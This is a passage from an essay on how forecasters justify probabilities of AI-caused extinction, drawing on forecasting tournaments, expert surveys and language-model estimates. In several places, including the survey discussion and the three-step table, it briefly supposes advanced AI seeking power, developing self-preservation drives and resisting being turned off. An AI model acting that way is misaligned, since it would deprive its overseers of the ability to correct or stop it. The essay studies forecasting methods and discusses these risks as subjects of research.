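The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because both groups moved in the same direction and superforecasters moved further. Months of debate in the XPT had produced no comparable convergence. But impact is a much milder subject than extinction, and the movement may have had nothing to do with argument. Both groups had watched nine months of progress in AI, and the institute had published the experts' earlier forecasts during that time.

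Some individuals' forecasts changed more than the averages did. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% (about 40 people) raised it by more than a level, and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than a level. Some of this must be noise, since few people would fill in six boxes identically after nine months even if their views had not changed. But some of the 29 presumably became much less impressed with AI while it was improving quickly, and it would be good to know why.

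The institute's post reports these changes but not the panellists' reasons for them. In the first round of rationales, in 2025, panellists with low forecasts argued that exponential growth always levels off, that regulation and physical bottlenecks would slow AI down, and that AI offers ordinary people little of what they want, such as cheaper healthcare. The following nine months provided a good deal of evidence about the first argument and very little about the third. If the stated reasons were the real ones, panellists who relied on the first should have revised their forecasts more than those who relied on the third.

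### What further waves could test

That prediction suggests a way to test whether a rationale records what a forecaster relied on. The institute could ask the Millennium Prize question again. Some people who gave low forecasts cited AI's poor scores on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and later models have scored much higher. Researchers could compare how much these people change their forecasts with how much others do who started from similar numbers but gave other reasons, such as the two-year waiting period.

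Suppose both groups started at 20%, and that the first has since risen to 40% and the second to 30%. The first group's odds have gone up by a factor of 2.7 and the second's by 1.7. The loss of the FrontierMath argument would then account for an extra factor of about 1.6. If instead both groups had risen to 30%, the argument was probably not doing much work in the first place. (Starting both groups at the same number allows for the usual drift towards the median.)

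This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, since nobody assigned the reasons at random. People who cite test scores may simply follow AI news more closely and react more to all of it. Panelists may also have picked up new arguments from the summaries the institute published between waves, so a changed rationale need not reflect a changed mind. The people who remain in the panel may also differ from those who leave. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third.

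LEAP can also test, as ACE could not, whether particular arguments about AI are associated with accurate forecasts about AI. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so each problem was worth nearly seven points. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030. If their recorded rationales share an argument that the others lacked, the institute could see what the same people wrote about catastrophe in the ninth wave.

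## What written rationales leave out

Someone who searched LEAP's rationales for an argument that the most accurate panellists shared would find only what they chose to write down, and still would not know how heavily each of them relied on a given argument. The XPT, the 2023 adversarial collaboration and Metaculus have similar gaps, though some gaps are much easier to fill than others.

### Equal arguments, unequal weights

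Suppose Priya and Tom both start at 0.38%, the superforecasters' final median for AI extinction in the XPT. Both write down the same three arguments for worry: AI is improving quickly, companies are racing one another, and nobody knows how to give an AI system the right goals. Priya thinks each of these is twice as likely to be true if AI is going to kill everyone as if it is not. If the arguments are independent, her odds rise by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which takes her to about 3%. Tom agrees that all three are true but thinks each is equally likely either way. His likelihood ratio for each is 1, so he stays at 0.38%.

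The two forecasters' odds differ eightfold, about as much as the median expert's and the median superforecaster's. A coder would still put both rationales in the same three argument categories. Neither forecaster holds an extreme view of any single argument, since a likelihood ratio of 2 would only move someone from 50% to 67%.

Readers can't work out Priya's weights from her final number either. An eightfold rise could come from three arguments that each double the estimate, or from one that multiplies it by eight and two that leave it unchanged. The difference matters if events undermine one of the arguments. If the companies agreed to stop racing, Priya would fall to 1.5%, but someone who had relied entirely on the race would fall back to 0.38%, and someone who had relied entirely on the difficulty of alignment would stay at 3%.

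Something like this seems to have happened with the XPT's questions on nuclear war. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader who had checked the arguments recalled that the forecasters had the right considerations in mind, but thought they had still arrived at too high a number. The superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at 7.4 times the risk from engineered pathogens. Toby Ord's book has nuclear war at about a thirtieth of the risk from engineered pandemics. (Ord was estimating existential catastrophe in general, so part of the difference is one of definition.)

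AI experts may also give the same consideration different weights. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 of them, mostly academics, to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Safety researchers and academics gave similar answers on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control (3.71 and 3.35), but they differed much more on whether people overstate the catastrophic risks (1.57 and 3.27). A rationale that mentioned only the drives would not explain that gap. Part of the gap may come from another belief, since the academics were also more inclined to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (2.93 against 1.29). The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

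The adversarial collaboration handled this problem better than the other projects because it asked for conditional forecasts. An easier method would be to ask forecasters what number they would give if they stopped believing each argument in turn. Priya should say 1.5% whichever argument she drops. If she instead said 2.8% each time, but 0.38% without all three, the arguments would be substitutes for one another, and refuting one would barely change her forecast. Few people could answer such questions precisely, but even rough answers would distinguish Priya from Tom.

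### Causes that people do not notice

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their own judgments, and report a plausible cause instead. In one experiment, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said no. A forecaster could likewise settle on a 1% chance of extinction because 1% is the smallest round number that comes to mind, then sincerely attribute the forecast to the difficulty of killing people in places as remote as the Sahara.

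Critics replied that the shoppers had no fair chance of answering correctly, because each saw the row only once, while the researchers discovered the effect of position by comparing many shoppers. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but less accurately when they explain themselves afterwards.

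The criticism supports the case for rationales, because a deliberate forecast involves steps that people attend to and often write down. Someone who writes "four past cases, average 2%, halved because safety research has improved" gives a calculation that a reader can repeat. But as with the choice of stockings, forecasters may not be able to report accurately why they chose those four cases, or why they halved the average instead of dividing it by ten.

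It also matters when people write. One XPT participant commented under the institute's announcement that they had spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, and by then the participant had forgotten nearly everything and had only their own notes. Those notes contained most of the reasoning the participant still had for later revisions. They are therefore a better guide to those revisions than the stocking experiment would suggest, but the participant had also lost any reasoning the notes left out.

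One result from the XPT suggests that the written reasons about AI were incomplete. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Arguments about AGI timelines can't explain much of that. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggested that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how well they expect regulators to respond to danger. A habit of choosing large or small numbers would produce the same correlation. The correlation could also be justified, because AI could make pathogens and wars more dangerous, so a consistent forecaster who worries about one should worry about all three. If that were the explanation, though, we should expect the rationales to mention it.

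### Explanations from language models

Language models are an extreme case of explanations that may have little to do with the numbers they accompany. Julian Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a survey question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment to 241 models from 33 developers. The prompt asked for a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely of four causes, and then a justification of up to 150 words. A language model produces its text in order, so an explanation that comes after the number can't have produced it. (Many of the models also generated reasoning before they answered, which Kauk did not analyse.)

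The median estimate was 10%, and 90% of the models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5% and the equivalent range was 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, including published polls, adjusted by the way developers align the models. If so, most of the models' explanations left out the source of the figure, since only 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or anything similar. The evidence for that source is circumstantial, and Kauk proposes testing it properly by keeping published estimates out of a model's training and seeing whether the answer changes.

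Longer reasoning made little difference to the estimates. Compared with medium reasoning, the odds were 5% higher with no reasoning and 7% higher with the maximum, and either difference could be chance. Price was a better predictor. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. A model is unlikely to give its own price as a reason, so, as with the stockings, the pattern appears only when someone compares many answers. However, price is also a proxy for capability, and more capable models may have better grounds for their estimates.

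None of this shows that human forecasters make up their reasons afterwards. Some XPT participants revised a forecast when a teammate pointed out a fact they had missed, which is good evidence that the fact changed their forecast. Kauk used a single English prompt and warns that "model outputs are not beliefs". The narrower lesson for people is that a fluent and relevant explanation is weak evidence that the reasons in it produced the number. Organizers could learn more by asking half of a tournament's forecasters to write their reasons before choosing a number and half to write them afterwards. If both halves gave similar numbers, writing out reasons first would have little effect on the forecasts.

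### Writing for an audience

XPT teammates voted on which explanations were most useful, LEAP's judges award prizes, and Metaculus readers upvote comments. Each arrangement gives writers a reason to choose evidence that will impress others.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 1% and has five independent considerations. Three double the odds and two halve them, so her odds double overall and she ends at 2%. She writes up only the three that raise the odds, because they make a simpler case. A reader who starts at 1% and takes her text as all the relevant evidence will multiply the odds by eight and arrive at 7.5%. She hasn't said anything false, and her own forecast is correct given what she knows.

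Readers can check for omissions by comparing the rationale with the forecaster's probability. A forecast of 2% next to three strong arguments for worry is a sign that the rationale leaves something out. This is a good reason to print the probability beside the rationale. The organisers of ACE did not do this when they showed tips to other forecasters. Readers can also allow for selection, because an advocate who could choose any argument and offers only a weak one probably had nothing better.

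Experts seem to resist persuasive texts. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* news article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the four clearly changed their opinions. One respondent complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even readers who distrust a one-sided text still don't know what its author left out.

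The best remedy for these omissions is to involve an opponent. In the adversarial collaboration, each call included someone from the other side to supply the missing considerations. LEAP does not pair panellists with opponents, but it could ask each panellist for the strongest reason to think their own forecast is wrong.

### Who held which reason

A team rationale can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose three people break AI catastrophe into three steps, and each person estimates the probability of every step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

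| Member | AGI arrives by 2070 | It seeks power | People fail to stop it | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8.1% |
| Omar | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8.1% |
| Ruth | 10% | 90% | 90% | 8.1% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 90% | |

Whoever writes the summary can truthfully report that most of the team expects AGI, that most expect it to seek power and that most doubt anyone could stop it. Multiplying the median probabilities for these three claims gives 73%, nine times the probability any member gives to all three being true. Each member has a different reason to think the risk is low, so in the summary all three reasons look like minority opinions. Philosophers call a milder, yes-or-no version of this problem the discursive dilemma.

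This limit applies mainly to the XPT. One participant remembered their team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, so even a member might have struggled to say who believed what. Individual answers allow much better analysis. For instance, Field found that people who thought AI systems would be mere tools also tended to think the risks were overstated. This was possible because each respondent had rated both statements, and the link could not have been found from a summary of the group's overall view of each one.

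The case for merging members' comments into summaries is practical, since hardly anyone will read five million words. But the organisers have the original comments and forecasts, so they could label each argument in a summary with a code for each member who made it.

### Arguments that people have not met

If a rationale doesn't mention an argument, the forecaster may have rejected it, thought it too obvious to mention, or never heard of it. The third possibility is surprisingly common among AI experts. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results that is the share who knew it fairly well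 or better.) A rationale is unlikely to reveal such gaps, because few people would volunteer that they haven't read the literature.

Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The survey partly supports this. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was only .23, or about 5% of the variation. The survey also can't show whether familiarity or concern came first, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

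Familiarity with a term is also a poor measure of whether someone knows the idea. About half the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most did not know the term. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with the harder concepts in machine learning. The survey had a response rate of about 10% and asked respondents whether they agreed with statements, so we can't use it to estimate how much unfamiliarity changes anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

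Forecasting projects could check this with little effort. After a panellist submits a forecast, the organisers could show them a list of standard arguments on both sides and ask which ones they had considered. The list would have to come after the forecast because it would teach panellists the arguments. Any changes panellists made to their forecasts after seeing the list would also be informative.

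### Borrowed numbers and unwritten experience

A forecaster may write down her own reasons and then report a number that comes partly from other people. Suppose her arguments lead her to 10%, and she sees that the group's median is 1%. She trusts the group about as much as herself, so she reports 3.2%, which is halfway between the two on the log-odds scale. If her rationale contains only her arguments, readers will think those arguments led her to 3.2% rather than 10%.

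Deferring to other forecasters can be sensible, and it may be the best method available to someone who knows little about AI. A tournament can still capture the forecaster's own view by recording one estimate before they see anyone else's and another afterwards, as the XPT did with its private first stage.

Experience can give forecasters evidence that they can't put into words. A person who has answered hundreds of geopolitical questions may feel that 30% is too high for a coup without being able to say why. Her rationale will look thin, but her forecast may be better than that of someone who writes three good paragraphs. In ACE, past accuracy predicted forecasters' later accuracy better than the quality markers in their text did.

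An unexplained judgment deserves more credit when the person making it has had the chance to learn from mistakes. An engineer who works with AI agents every day finds out quickly when she has misjudged what they will do, so her hunches about next year's systems deserve some credit, but nobody gets that kind of feedback about extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that even for improbable events in general, researchers do not know whether an off-the-cuff answer is better or worse than a carefully considered one. Organisers could at least ask forecasters how much of their number comes from arguments and how much from a general sense of the subject, then check their accuracy on short-term questions in the same field.

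### People who leave and things they cannot write

About half the XPT's experts dropped out, and their missing text limits what can be inferred about the whole group. Suppose that 40% of the experts who finished gave slow progress towards AGI as a reason for a low forecast. The share among all the experts could then be anywhere from about 20%, if none of those who left held that reason, to about 71%, if all of them did. Coding the surviving text more carefully would not narrow this range. However, some who left had already written rationales in earlier stages, and a short email to the others might have recovered their main reasons.

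The people who joined may also have been unusual. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that spending months in a forecasting tournament is a much stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster. The experts who accepted might therefore be more open to strange ideas, including arguments that AI could cause human extinction. The reader proposed giving everyone a personality test and recruiting a third group from university staff and doctoral students in unrelated fields. The idea is plausible and would cost little to test compared with the tournament, but it is still speculation.

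Some forecasters who stay in a tournament still withhold information. Karger and colleagues recognised in their 2022 proposal that a tournament could produce knowledge useful to people who want to do harm. A biologist who knows a workable way to make a pathogen with help from AI shouldn't describe it to a dozen anonymous teammates. She will probably write something like "AI could help make bioweapons", and won't answer a sceptic who asks how. The written case for high risk could then lack some of its most specific arguments. The case for low risk could also be incomplete if officials know of defences they can't discuss.

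There is no good evidence of how much XPT participants withheld, and a forecaster with nothing to withhold could also claim to have information they can't share. A few trusted reviewers could read such material privately and publish only their opinion of whether it supports the forecast. This would be slow and expensive, but it is hard to see how else readers could tell whether the claim is true.

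### How the response format changes small probabilities

When the institute showed members of the public the probabilities of some unlikely events, their median forecast for AI extinction fell from 2% to one in 30 million. Any rationale they might have written for 2% would have supported the lower figure equally well. The fall in the AI forecast is 13.3 on the log-odds scale, more than six times the final gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters. Their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to one in 15 million, according to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris.

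Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about what had caused the drop, because two things had changed. The later version asked people to answer in odds instead of percentages and showed them examples of rare events. One reader blamed the odds, because 0.1% feels low while one in a thousand feels high. Another expected the examples to matter more and offered a small bet on it. Separating the two effects would take four groups, one for each combination of answer format and examples shown or not shown.

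*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) offers some support for the first reader. It reports that people generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20". If so, someone who wants to express "very unlikely" would have to choose a smaller number when answering in odds. But this effect concerns how people perceive a number someone else gives them, and it seems far too weak to reduce a forecast by a factor of several hundred thousand, so the examples probably caused most of the reduction.

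Asking for percentages also biases answers, usually upwards. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", in which estimates of very small probabilities mostly err towards the middle because there is little room below them. Someone who believes 0.1% but prefers whole numbers has to write 0% or 1%, and 1% is ten times too high. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he remembered it, she told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI extinction, then put the chance at maybe 15%. Her stated reason, optimism, would have fitted 1% or 0.01% at least as well.

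It is unclear how far this applies to XPT participants. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect on them was probably smaller. The reader who had blamed the odds agreed, but added that even if a change of format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, it would transform the debate.

The wording of a question can change AI experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers on every prediction question. Those questions were about timelines, so they don't show how experts handle very small risks. Both groups in the XPT answered in the same format, so format could explain their disagreement only if it affected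 them differently, for example if superforecasters were more comfortable than experts entering a number like 0.01%.

Researchers can study the problem without waiting for 2100 by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. In 2024 Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. Only a few hundred people had taken part by then, and Karger warned that the result might not hold up. A question format that makes answers about lightning more accurate would correct how people use small numbers, but not what they believe about AI.

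Tournaments could also ask for comparisons alongside probabilities. A forecaster who puts AI extinction at 2% but ranks it as less likely than her own death by lightning has made a mistake in one of the two answers. She can correct it without changing her rationale.
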